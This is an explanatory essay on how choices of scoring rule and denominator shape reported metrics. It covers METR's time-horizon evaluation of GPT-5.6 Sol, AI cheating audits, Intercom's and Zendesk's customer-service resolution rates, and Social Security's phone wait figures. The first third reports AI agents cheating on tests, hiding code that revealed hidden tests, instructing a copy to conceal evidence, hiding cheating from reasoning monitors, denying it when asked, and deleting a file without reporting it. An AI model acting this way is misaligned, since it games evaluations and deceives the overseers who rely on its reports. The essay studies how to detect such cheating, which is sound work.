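METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

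| How METR scored cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Question it comes closest to answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks this agent completes within the rules, given how often it cheats? |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do on the runs where it doesn't cheat? |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks on which it can get a passing score by any means? |

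METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits a buyer who wants work done within the rules. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. An underestimate would matter to a regulator who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability.

Excluding the cheating runs can bias the result, because which runs are in the denominator then depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, this method removes many of its likely failures and makes it look more capable. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, while the longest task in the suite takes less than 30 hours.

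Counting cheating runs as successes measures how well the agent can pass the tests. A security team might want to know that, but it is a poor guide to how much engineering work the agent can do.

The results are so far apart because a flat curve turns a change in success rate into a much larger change in the horizon. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 40 honest passes, 30 honest failures and 30 passes by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are left out and 70% if they count as successes. With a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's, moving from 40% to 70% at that length makes the 50% horizon about eight times longer.

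METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

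This evidence also has weaknesses. The scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating, and METR can't use a trend to detect a model that departs from it. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions. But METR only needed to know roughly whether the model was far ahead of its predecessors, and several imperfect sources can support that judgment better than a time horizon that changes more than twentyfold with the scoring rule.

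All three horizons also depend on METR finding the cheating, because a run that nobody flags counts as an ordinary success whichever rule METR uses. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review what it finds. Some cheating probably still goes undetected. When METR (2025) released a dataset of agent runs, it included 8,229 that it presumed were benign but had not reviewed by hand, and it expected about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. Researchers can correct a rate for such misses by auditing a sample of runs.

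### When detected cheating falls

A later model with fewer detected cheats may be more honest or better at hiding what it does. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. It said it could become more worried about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents, including some in which the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR had seen the model reason about the test environment.

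With only one detector, an overseer has reason to worry about any result, since frequent cheating is a problem and rare cheating may mean the detector is missing it. A second detector that works differently can help the overseer tell a real drop in cheating from cheating the first one missed. If the agent's written reasoning and an inspection of its solutions both show less cheating, the improvement is much more likely to be real.

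A training run at Google shows the two kinds of evidence moving in opposite directions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

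- The frequency of words related to cheating in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of its solutions that are associated with cheating increased by 26%.
- The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Over this training run, an overseer who searched the reasoning for words that suggest cheating would have seen a large improvement, even though the solutions showed more signs of cheating.

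These percentages have different denominators. The 36.4% is a share of the cheating that Google identified, so it doesn't mean that the model secretly cheated on more than a third of its tasks. The 61% describes terminology, and the number of openly discussed cheats may have fallen much less. If total cheating had risen by 26%, for example, the last pair of figures would mean that the cheating the model mentioned fell by only about 10%.

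Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the cheating-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording, but the reported comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it is not evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating. The run was also small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

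Asking an agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

A measured cheating rate can depend more on how thoroughly auditors search than on how the agents behave. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares its own audit with two earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another team had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks, audited every run individually, and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

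The figures differ partly because they use different denominators. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, and the equivalent figure for Kouremetis is 15.4%, the difference between the pass rate and the honest pass rate. That is still about 50 times as high as NIST's, but the audits may have covered different models and test conditions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better detection. NIST warns that its cheating figures reflect what its current tool detected and should not be taken as absolute claims about any model.

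Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. He audited every run, so this is better evidence of a real fall than a keyword count would be. However, four models cheated more after such instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. A detector limited to web searches would have exaggerated the improvement.

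### What Gray Swan counts as cheating

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

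According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did serious harm without needing to exploit a bug in a test. METR would count the deletion as cheating only if the task had disallowed it.

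METR's results can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because the two organisations used different tasks and different definitions. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Sol had one of the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have almost eliminated the problem between the two models, but showing that would require results for both on the same test.

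Comparisons within the tracker are safer, because every model faces the same scenarios. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, though the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% may be. Faisal reports five repetitions of each variant. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and a rate of 0.8% would be a single run. The average also doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. An agent would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated 4% of the time in all of them.

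Some readers want the rates to predict behaviour outside the test. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, emphasises the idea that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. The hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require criterion evidence, such as comparing the models' rates on the tracker with their records in high-stakes work.

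Such predictions are difficult because the same model may cheat rarely in one setting and constantly in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A company that plans to run agents in teams should therefore measure cheating in teams, with the same instructions and shared records that the agents will have in use.

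## Customer service agents: what counts as a resolved conversation

Companies whose agents talk to real customers often count a conversation as resolved based on what the customer does next. Fin, a customer service agent from the software company Intercom, is a useful example because its definitions are public. Intercom has since renamed itself after the agent, and had more than 30,000 business customers when Salesforce completed its purchase of the company on 10 September (Salesforce, 2026).

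### Confirmed and assumed resolutions

Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* lists two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies positively after Fin's last answer, such as by writing "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after the answer without asking for a person or saying that it didn't help. For companies that use Fin with another vendor's help desk, Fin's pricing page sets the wait before a resolution is assumed at 24 hours of silence.

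The rule has some sensible limits. Fin's last message must be an answer, so a greeting or an unanswered clarifying question doesn't count. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the resolution.

The resolution rate combines both kinds, although companies can also see them separately. Confirmed resolutions are better evidence that Fin helped, but counting only those would understate how often it helps, because many satisfied customers leave without saying thank you.

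Confirmed resolutions also depend on software that classifies each reply as positive or not. Ribeiro (2025), in *Was that helpful?*, compared the language model that Intercom used for this with a smaller classifier. The two agreed on the type of feedback 96.5% of the time, but the smaller one was trained on the larger one's labels, so they probably shared many mistakes. Ribeiro then had a third model, Claude 4 Sonnet, label 5,000 examples independently. Intercom's language model detected only 77% of the replies that Claude labelled negative, and about 14% of the replies that Intercom's model labelled positive were not positive according to Claude.

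In one example, Fin told a customer that only a person could unlock their card and offered to arrange that. The customer replied "Yes please", which Intercom's language model treated as positive feedback about the answer. These percentages aren't error rates for resolutions, because Claude makes mistakes too and a customer's later messages can correct a misread reply. But they do show that some "confirmed" resolutions may come from customers who were still asking for help.

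### How often silence means the customer gave up

Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied chats with human agents in which customers wrote a message while waiting in a queue, then sent nothing after an agent joined. Some of these customers had read the agent's answer and left satisfied. Others had given up before the agent arrived but hadn't closed the chat, which the paper calls silent abandonment. The timestamps look the same in both cases, and as far as the researchers know, every company counts both groups as served.

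Across 17 companies, these ambiguous conversations made up 3% to 70% of the total, with an average of 22%. The paper's abstract gives that range as the share of customers who abandoned silently, but in the analysis it is an upper bound, because some of these customers did get help.

To separate the two groups, the researchers obtained 332,978 conversations that a US telecommunications company had handled in May 2017, of which about 24.4% were ambiguous. They read a random sample of 650 ambiguous conversations and judged that 308 of the customers, or 47%, had silently abandoned the queue. They then trained a classifier on the words in the conversations and on details such as waiting times. It correctly labelled 91 of 100 conversations held back for testing, and it classified 51.8% of all the ambiguous conversations as silent abandonment.

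The company's records showed that 5.1% of customers had abandoned the queue. Adding the silent cases raised this to 17.7%. Using the 47% from the hand-labelled sample instead gives 16.7%, so the conclusion hardly depends on the classifier. Including the silent cases also raised the company's estimate of how long customers waited before giving up, from an average of 7.3 minutes to 15.9.

These percentages don't apply to Fin, because those customers left before getting an answer, and Fin must have given an answer for a resolution to be assumed. But they show how badly a company can misjudge its service by treating silence as success. It is similarly unclear whether callers who leave an automated phone menu got what they needed, and Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of callers abandoned one.

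Companies also have to decide how long a silence must last before they count a conversation as over. Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov (2026), in *What You Say Versus When You Say It*, point out that closing a chat too early can lead customers to contact the company again, while waiting too long wastes agents' capacity.

### A deflection rate that rises as service gets worse

Fin's deflection rate is the share of conversations involving Fin that were either resolved or abandoned by the customer, before getting an answer or after reacting negatively to the last answer. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists it as one of three key metrics at the top of Intercom's report template, along with the resolution rate and a customer experience score.

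Suppose Fin is involved in 500 conversations a month, and the company then makes it harder to reach a person. Fifty customers who would otherwise have reached a person tell Fin that its answer was useless and leave.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 250 | 250 |
| Left before getting an answer | 30 | 30 |
| Left after reacting negatively | 20 | 70 |
| Passed to a person | 200 | 150 |
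| Resolution rate | 50% | 50% |
| Deflection rate | 60% | 70% |

The deflection rate rose by 10 points because 50 more customers left unhappy, so a higher rate here reflects worse service. The resolution rate can also rise when customers leave unhappy. If 25 of those 50 had left without complaining, they would have counted as assumed resolutions and raised the resolution rate to 55%.

Deflection is more useful to a manager estimating how many conversations staff will have to handle. When evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked other Intercom users about resolution quality, one said that deflection generally mattered more in his experience. He worked with software products where over half of support cases came from user errors or unwillingness to read the documentation. Even for planning staffing levels, though, deflection overstates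 the work saved if customers who leave unhappy phone the company the next day.

### From 33% to 50% with no more conversations resolved

In July 2026, Intercom changed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate for existing customers. In an example from Fin's notice about the change, a company had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750, had the opportunity to answer in 500, and resolved 250. Intercom calls the 250 conversations in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer "constrained", and no longer counts Fin as involved in them.

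| Metric | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 / 1,000 = 75% | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 / 750 = 33% | 250 / 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 / 1,000 = 25% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |

The automation rate is the involvement rate multiplied by the resolution rate. It stays at 25% because multiplying the two cancels out the number of conversations involving Fin.

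Intercom argues that constrained conversations skewed the two other rates and made it harder to see how well Fin performed and how to improve it. This is a good argument for measuring the quality of Fin's answers, because Fin's score shouldn't drop when a company's own rules send certain topics to staff or when someone types "Hi" and leaves. The dashboard now also shows why Fin couldn't answer, which Intercom's customers couldn't see before.

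The new rule also excludes customers who ask for a person before asking a question. Fin has not given them a bad answer, but an overseer would need to count them to know how many customers will accept help from an AI agent.

A more serious problem is that a company can now raise its resolution rate by no longer giving Fin the conversations it rarely resolves. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations are billing disputes, and Fin resolves only 10 of them. If the company sends all billing disputes straight to staff, Fin resolves 240 of the remaining 400, and its resolution rate rises from 50% to 60%. Under the old rule, the rate would have fallen from 33% to 32%. The automation rate also falls, from 25% to 24%. Sending disputes to staff may well be the right decision, but the ten-point rise doesn't mean Fin has become better at answering questions.

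Intercom was fairly open about the redefinition. It published both formulas, labelled the old metrics "legacy", and let customers switch between old and new figures on standard dashboards until 3 August. It also calculated the new rates back to 1 October 2025.

Readers could still be misled, because companies' existing custom reports keep the old rule, while new chart templates use the new one. Two charts in the same company could therefore show resolution rates of 33% and 50% for the same month. Intercom also did not regenerate historical trends, so a manager who compares an old trend with a new figure may mistake the rule change for an improvement. Comparisons with periods before October 2025 have to use the legacy metric.

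Buyers should also ask which denominator each advertised average uses. Intercom gave Fin's average resolution rate as 67% in about March 2026 and described it as rising by 1% a month. By mid-June, Fin's guarantee page listed 76%, a figure Salesforce repeated in September. That rise is faster than the earlier trend, but the 76% appeared before the new rule reached customers' dashboards, so the redefinition may not explain it.

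Dawn P's *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate* recommends the automation rate as the headline figure for executives and suggests pairing it with the customer experience score. The automation rate is better than the resolution rate for judging how much work Fin takes off staff, because excluding difficult topics doesn't improve it. But it includes assumed resolutions. It also includes conversations in which an employee approved Fin's draft before Fin sent it, so it doesn't measure how much Fin does without human attention.

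According to Dawn P, the automation rate leaves out "Custom Answers", which come from fixed workflows, but Fin's metric definitions include them in the resolution rate. If 30 of the 250 resolutions were Custom Answers, multiplying the two rates would give 25%, while counting only the other 220 resolutions would give 22%.

### Who gains from each definition

Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, so its revenue depends on the numerator of the resolution rate. The 2026 redefinition changed only the denominator, so it did not affect bills.

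Sher confirms in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a company pays when a frustrated customer gets an answer from Fin and leaves. The company also pays if a member of staff steps in after Fin's answer, provided the customer hasn't asked for more help. It doesn't pay if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person.

Intercom's rule for customers who ask for a person is harder to defend. A company can set Fin to collect information from these customers, and if one then stops replying, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Yet on the same page, Intercom promises that companies won't pay when a customer explicitly asks for a human agent. For companies using other help desks, Fin's pricing page classes a conversation as unresolved if the customer asked for a person.

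In the short term, Intercom gains when more silent customers count as resolved. If 40 of the 250 resolutions were wrong, the client would pay $247.50 for 210 real resolutions, or about $1.18 each. But Intercom also has a reason to avoid such errors, because clients who notice them may leave. Ribeiro warns that mistaking a bad experience for a good one abandons the user and charges the client unfairly.

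The choice of denominator can also determine whether a customer is paid. Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* offers $1 million to customers in a special programme if their resolution rate stays below 65%. The programme is for companies with more than 250,000 conversations a month. Suppose Fin is active in 75% of a company's conversations, can answer in 50% and resolves 35%. Its resolution rate is 47% (35/75) under the old rule and 70% (35/50) under the new one, so the company would qualify for the payment only under the old rule. Customers joining the programme would benefit from a contract that states which rule applies.

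The new rule also benefits a support manager with a resolution rate target, but it gives a finance director no new information for deciding how many staff to hire, because Fin still resolves the same number of conversations.

### Zendesk's wider numerator

Zendesk, a competing vendor, also changed its headline rate in 2026, but it did so by counting more conversations in the numerator. Its system waits 72 hours for the customer to follow up, then uses a language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk calls a conversation that passes this check a "verified resolution" and one that fails it a "contained resolution".

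Before 18 May, only verified resolutions counted towards the automated resolution rate. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), contained resolutions now count as well, so the rate includes conversations that failed Zendesk's own check. For a company with 1,000 conversations, 300 of them verified and 200 contained, the rate rises from 30% to 50%.

Zendesk says the new rate gives customers a more accurate view of how much work their agents handle. That is reasonable if readers understand the rate as a measure of workload, and the dashboard shows verified and unverified resolutions separately. Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, which is more cautious than Intercom's approach. Under Intercom's rules, a company would usually pay for a conversation in which the customer stopped replying, with no check on whether the answer had helped.

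The two vendors also treated past data differently. Zendesk reclassified conversations from up to two years back, which prevents a false jump in the rate in May 2026. But a manager who wrote down a rate of 30% in April could later find 50% on the dashboard for the same month. Zendesk kept the old statuses in its data exports for another six months, so companies had that long to save them (Zendesk, 2026).

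Zendesk's verification is probably better than relying on silence alone, but the language model receives only the text, as did the AI judge that missed most failures in Im's experiment. A polite conversation in which the agent promises a refund could pass the check even if the refund never arrives.

A buyer can't compare the two headline rates directly because Zendesk's denominator includes conversations that the agent passed to staff under the company's rules. Fin's automation rate is more comparable to Zendesk's because it also divides by all conversations.

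### Checking whether customers come back

If customers often return soon after a resolution, many of those resolutions were probably wrong. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026) asked Intercom in May for a metric based on this idea, and Intercom marked the request as released on 23 June. The recontact rate is the percentage of conversations that a customer started within 24 hours of an earlier resolution, and 48-hour and 72-hour versions are also available.

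The recontact rate is a share of all conversations, not just resolved ones, which makes it less useful as a criterion for resolutions. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations, Fin resolves 250 of them, and 25 of those customers start a new conversation within a day. The recontact rate is 2.5%, although customers came back after 10% of the resolutions. If Fin later resolves only 100 of 1,000 conversations and 20 of those customers come back, the recontact rate improves to 2%, even though the share of resolutions followed by a new conversation has doubled to 20%.

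An overseer can fix this by dividing returns by resolutions. They can also check that the earlier resolutions were Fin's, since the published definition covers any previous resolution. Even then, some customers return with an unrelated question, and others give up or phone instead, so a low recontact rate is weak evidence that customers got what they needed.

In the thread that evidueMaker started, one user explains how to find customers who return through another channel. The company exports Fin's resolved conversations and matches them with contacts in its other systems by email address or phone number. It flags any contact within 72 hours, repeats the search for seven days, and reads a sample to separate repeat problems from new ones.

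Customers' own audits have produced very different results. bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, reviewed four weeks in which Fin took part in 40 conversations and marked 16 as resolved. The poster judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those 16 and put the true resolution rate at 12.5%, but those counts give 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. The 9 errors make up 56% of the marked resolutions, though with only 16 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 77%.

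In evidueMaker's thread, a user with about 2,000 conversations a month reported only a handful of wrong resolutions. Both accounts are anecdotes from users judging their own cases, and several people in these discussions were building or selling tools to audit Fin. The two users may also have meant different things by a wrong resolution. The second said Fin had almost always given a good answer, and mostly blamed customers who hadn't followed it or didn't like it. An auditor of answer quality might accept that reasoning, but those customers still left without a solution.

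Even Intercom has described its rules incorrectly. At an event in May 2025, it said that a conversation would not count as a Fin resolution if a member of staff replied after Fin, but it later retracted this on the forum. A company can count such cases itself to see how much the rule matters. Someone who had built a tool for this also described a manual method in a reply to another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025). The company exports a month of conversations, with seven extra days on either side, and counts the resolved ones in which a member of staff replied after Fin's last answer.

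When Fin can issue refunds or cancel subscriptions, the company can compare conversations with its billing records and look for cases where Fin reported a refund but no money moved. This is a stronger criterion than anything the customer does next, because it finds the error even if the customer thanked Fin and never came back.

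## Social Security's telephone metrics in 2025

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits and answers questions about them on a national 800 number. Like the companies that use Fin, it has moved many of these conversations from staff to software. Unlike those companies, it reports its figures to Congress and the public, and its callers can't switch to another provider. In 2025, a senator challenged the agency's main figure for phone waits. Auditors found that the agency had calculated the figure correctly, but callers who reached an employee had waited about six times that long on average.

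### A disputed average

In June 2025, Social Security's website put the average speed of answer at 19.2 minutes for the fiscal year that began in October, and a spokesperson gave a more recent figure of 12 minutes. USA Today (2025) reported that the agency had stopped publishing 34 real-time metrics, including how long callers would wait for a person. Frank Bisignano, who had become commissioner in May, told a House panel that he didn't want to discourage people from calling (Luhby, *Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes*).

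Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had her staff phone the line. Her office reported in *New War Room Investigation Reveals Trump Admin Dishonesty* (2025) that more than half of their calls never reached a person and that the wait for the rest averaged 102 minutes. A chart on the agency's website also showed fewer than 10% of calls answered within 20 minutes, and Warren told Bisignano that this made an average below 20 minutes impossible.

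The chart and the average can disagree if they treat callbacks differently. A caller who gets a callback after 90 minutes could appear in the chart as a 90-minute wait and in the average as no wait. This is probably what happened, because the website described its average as excluding callback time.

Bisignano agreed to an independent review, and Warren formally requested one in July. The SSA Office of the Inspector General published the resulting report, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), on 22 December.

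### Why a callback counts as zero minutes

The audit explains how the agency records a call from someone who wants to speak to an employee:

1. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers a callback. The caller can hang up and keep their place in the queue.
2. If the caller accepts the first offer, the agency records a wait of zero minutes.
3. If the caller stays on the line, the time on hold counts, even if they accept a later offer.
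4. The time between accepting a callback and receiving it never counts.

The agency's earlier goal statement, *Improve the National 800 Number Service*, defined the metric differently, as the time from when a call enters the queue until an employee answers. Read literally, that definition would include the wait for a callback, because the caller is still in the queue.

Most people who reached an employee did so through a callback, so the rule has a large effect. The table uses the audit's figures for fiscal year 2025, except the average hold time, which comes from Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*.

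| How the caller reached an employee | Calls | Average wait | Wait that the agency counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on hold | 9.3 million | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Received a callback | 23.8 million | 109 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Both groups together | 33.1 million | About 95 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 17-minute figure is close to the official average, which is 15 minutes in the audit and 15.9 in Nextgov's article. We calculated the 95-minute figure, which does not appear in the audit.

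Nextgov's figure of 15.9 almost exactly matches a simple average of the twelve monthly figures, which gives quiet months as much weight as busy ones. Its 59 minutes may have the same flaw. A second calculation avoids this flaw by using only the audit's annual figures. Spread over all 33.1 million answered calls, the callback waits average 78 minutes per call, and adding the official 15 minutes gives 93. Both calculations show that the average caller who reached an employee had waited about an hour and a half.

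The full records only partly support Warren's survey. According to Nextgov, callers who stayed on hold in June waited 64.5 minutes on average, much less than the 102 minutes her staff experienced. The official average for that month was 13.3 minutes, which was further from those callers' average wait than her staff's figure was.

### The agency's case for its metric

*Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (Office of Rep. Larson, 2026) quotes Bisignano defending the calculation at a June 2026 hearing: "We measure it the same way every industry does." The agency had used the metric before he arrived. Luhby notes that it was on the agency's website under President Biden. The zero-minute rule must date back to at least October 2024, since the official average that month was 13 minutes even though callers who stayed on hold waited 51 minutes and the others waited 109 minutes for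 a callback.

A better argument for the metric is that waiting for a callback is less of a burden than staying on hold. Someone expecting a call can cook dinner, so the 95-minute figure, which adds callback minutes to hold minutes, overstates the burden. Counting callbacks as zero is reasonable if the agency wants to know how long callers stay on hold.

Most callers want to know how long it will take to speak to someone, and the reported average is not a reasonable answer. It isn't even the average wait for callers who hold, because it counts people who didn't hold as waiting zero minutes. The agency encouraged the wrong reading in its press release on the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), which said that the "average wait time" had fallen to 7 minutes in September. Callers who held that month waited 19 minutes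 on average, and the rest waited about an hour for a callback.

### The 25 million calls that ended without service

The average speed of answer covers only calls that an employee answered. Of roughly 94 million calls in fiscal year 2025, about 25 million ended without service. In about 3 million of these, the caller heard a message to try again later because the queues were full. In March 2025, 29.4% of callers who wanted to speak to an employee got this message.

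The agency classified most of the others as abandoned, but that category also includes callbacks it never made. The system cancels any callbacks that employees haven't made by the end of the day. The agency therefore puts a person who waited all afternoon for a callback that never came in the same category as someone who hung up, and the official average excludes both.

Adding these calls to the average wouldn't solve the problem. Callers who gave up had waited 22 to 38 minutes on average, depending on the month, so including them would raise the official average but lower the 95-minute one. Reporting the share of callers who got through as a separate figure is more informative.

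The two figures can move in opposite directions. A table the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Susan Collins compares the October-to-April period across three successive fiscal years.

| October to April | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 34.0 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| Answer rate | 54.7% | 48.4% | 75% |
| Calls that employees answered | 16.3 million | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |

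Between the first and second periods, the average speed of answer improved by 40% while the answer rate got worse. An overseer who used the average speed of answer to judge whether people could get through would have thought access was improving when it was getting worse. The comparison has some weaknesses, because the agency changed phone systems in August 2024 and the auditors didn't check its figures for fiscal year 2024.

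The official average wait can fall when queues get longer, because it counts callbacks as zero wait. Suppose 400 of 1,000 callers hold for 30 minutes and the other 600 get a callback after an hour. The official average is 12 minutes. If the queues lengthen so that holding takes 50 minutes and a callback takes 90, more people will probably accept the callback. If only 200 still hold, the official average falls to 10 minutes, even though both groups are waiting longer.

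### Real improvements

By the end of fiscal year 2025, service had improved on every measure of waiting in the audit.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average time on hold, for callers who held | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
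| Abandoned calls | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

The comparison with January overstates the agency's improvement, because a new law affecting more than 3 million beneficiaries had led many of them to call. Compared with October, a fairer baseline, hold times still fell by more than 60% and callback waits by more than 40%.

The agency had a new phone system that could hold more calls. In July 2025, it also began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to answer the 800 number, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month.

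However, the metric covers only the 800 number, and about four in ten calls to the agency go directly to field offices. The table sent to Collins shows that from October 2025 to April 2026, field office staff answered 20% fewer calls than in the same months two years earlier, while employees answered 40% more calls on the 800 number. In total, employees answered about 12% more calls, so a manager who looked only at the 800 number would greatly overestimate the progress. The auditors didn't examine how the transfers affected field offices.

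### Counting automated calls

Software handled about 35 million calls in fiscal year 2025, slightly more than employees answered. According to the audit, software handled an average of almost 2.9 million a month, up from about 300,000 the year before.

The automation count includes more than AI. It combines a chatbot that answers 74 common questions with an automated phone menu that lets callers check the status of a claim or order a replacement Medicare card. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* attributes nearly 41% of calls to the bot, citing the agency, but that is probably the share for all automation. The audit's figure for the menu and chatbot together was 37% for the year.

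Until April 2025, the agency overcounted calls because it counted each response from the automated system as a separate call. Someone who asked about a replacement card and then about the location of an office was counted as two calls. According to the audit, the figures are accurate only from May onwards, but the audit's annual total includes the earlier months.

The audit and the table sent to Collins together give a rough idea of the error. From October to April, the agency counted 24.7 million automated calls, or 3.5 million a month. From May to September, under the corrected rule, it counted about 10 million, or 2 million a month. Average monthly incoming calls also fell, but only by about 17%, so the old rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

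The starting figure of 300,000 automated calls a month is also doubtful, because the table shows 6.7 million for October 2023 to April 2024, or nearly a million a month. If the table is right, the audit's 2.9 million a month was about three times the earlier level, not almost ten times, and the 2 million a month under the corrected rule was about twice that level.

Both the agency and the audit claim that the 800 number served 65% more callers than in the previous year, and these errors affect that claim. Calls handled by automation count as callers served. From October to April, the period the table covers, these calls made up 94% of the increase over the year before.

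Even a correct count wouldn't show whether automation helped people. The agency counts a call as handled if the caller used the automated system and never went through to an employee, much as Intercom assumes that a silent customer is satisfied. KFF Health News describes John McGing, a former agency employee who called about preventing overpayments to his son and got stock answers to other questions. He eventually reached a person, but if he had given up after one of those answers, the agency would probably have counted his call as handled.

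In fiscal year 2025, 87% of callers who responded to the agency's survey said their issue was resolved on the first contact. But only callers who spoke to an employee could take the survey. Those who dealt only with software could leave feedback on the agency's website, which few people are likely to do after a bad phone call.

The best available evidence is the number of callers who gave up. From May to September, 3.8 million people hung up on the automated system without giving a response or completing a task, compared with 10 million handled calls. More than a quarter of the calls that ended in the automated system therefore achieved nothing. Nobody knows how many of the other callers got the right answer. The agency could learn more by checking how many of them phoned again within a few days.

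### Two readings of the same audit

In its press release, the agency quoted the audit's finding that its published phone metrics "were accurate" and that its performance had improved. Warren told Nextgov that the audit showed Bisignano had lied, that true waits were more than three times as long as he claimed, and that tens of millions of callers could not get help.

The audit supported both the agency and Warren on their main points. The auditors recalculated the monthly metrics from the year's phone system data, compared them with the agency's published figures, and found that the agency had applied its own rule correctly to the average speed of answer. The hold times in the audit also support Warren's "three times", since 59 minutes is almost four times the official average.

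Both sides also overstated their case. The audit did not find that the agency's metrics fairly represented callers' waits, and the automated call count was inaccurate until May. Warren's figure of "tens of millions of callers" was a count of calls, so someone who tried five times was counted five times. The audit also does not address whether Bisignano intended to mislead anyone.

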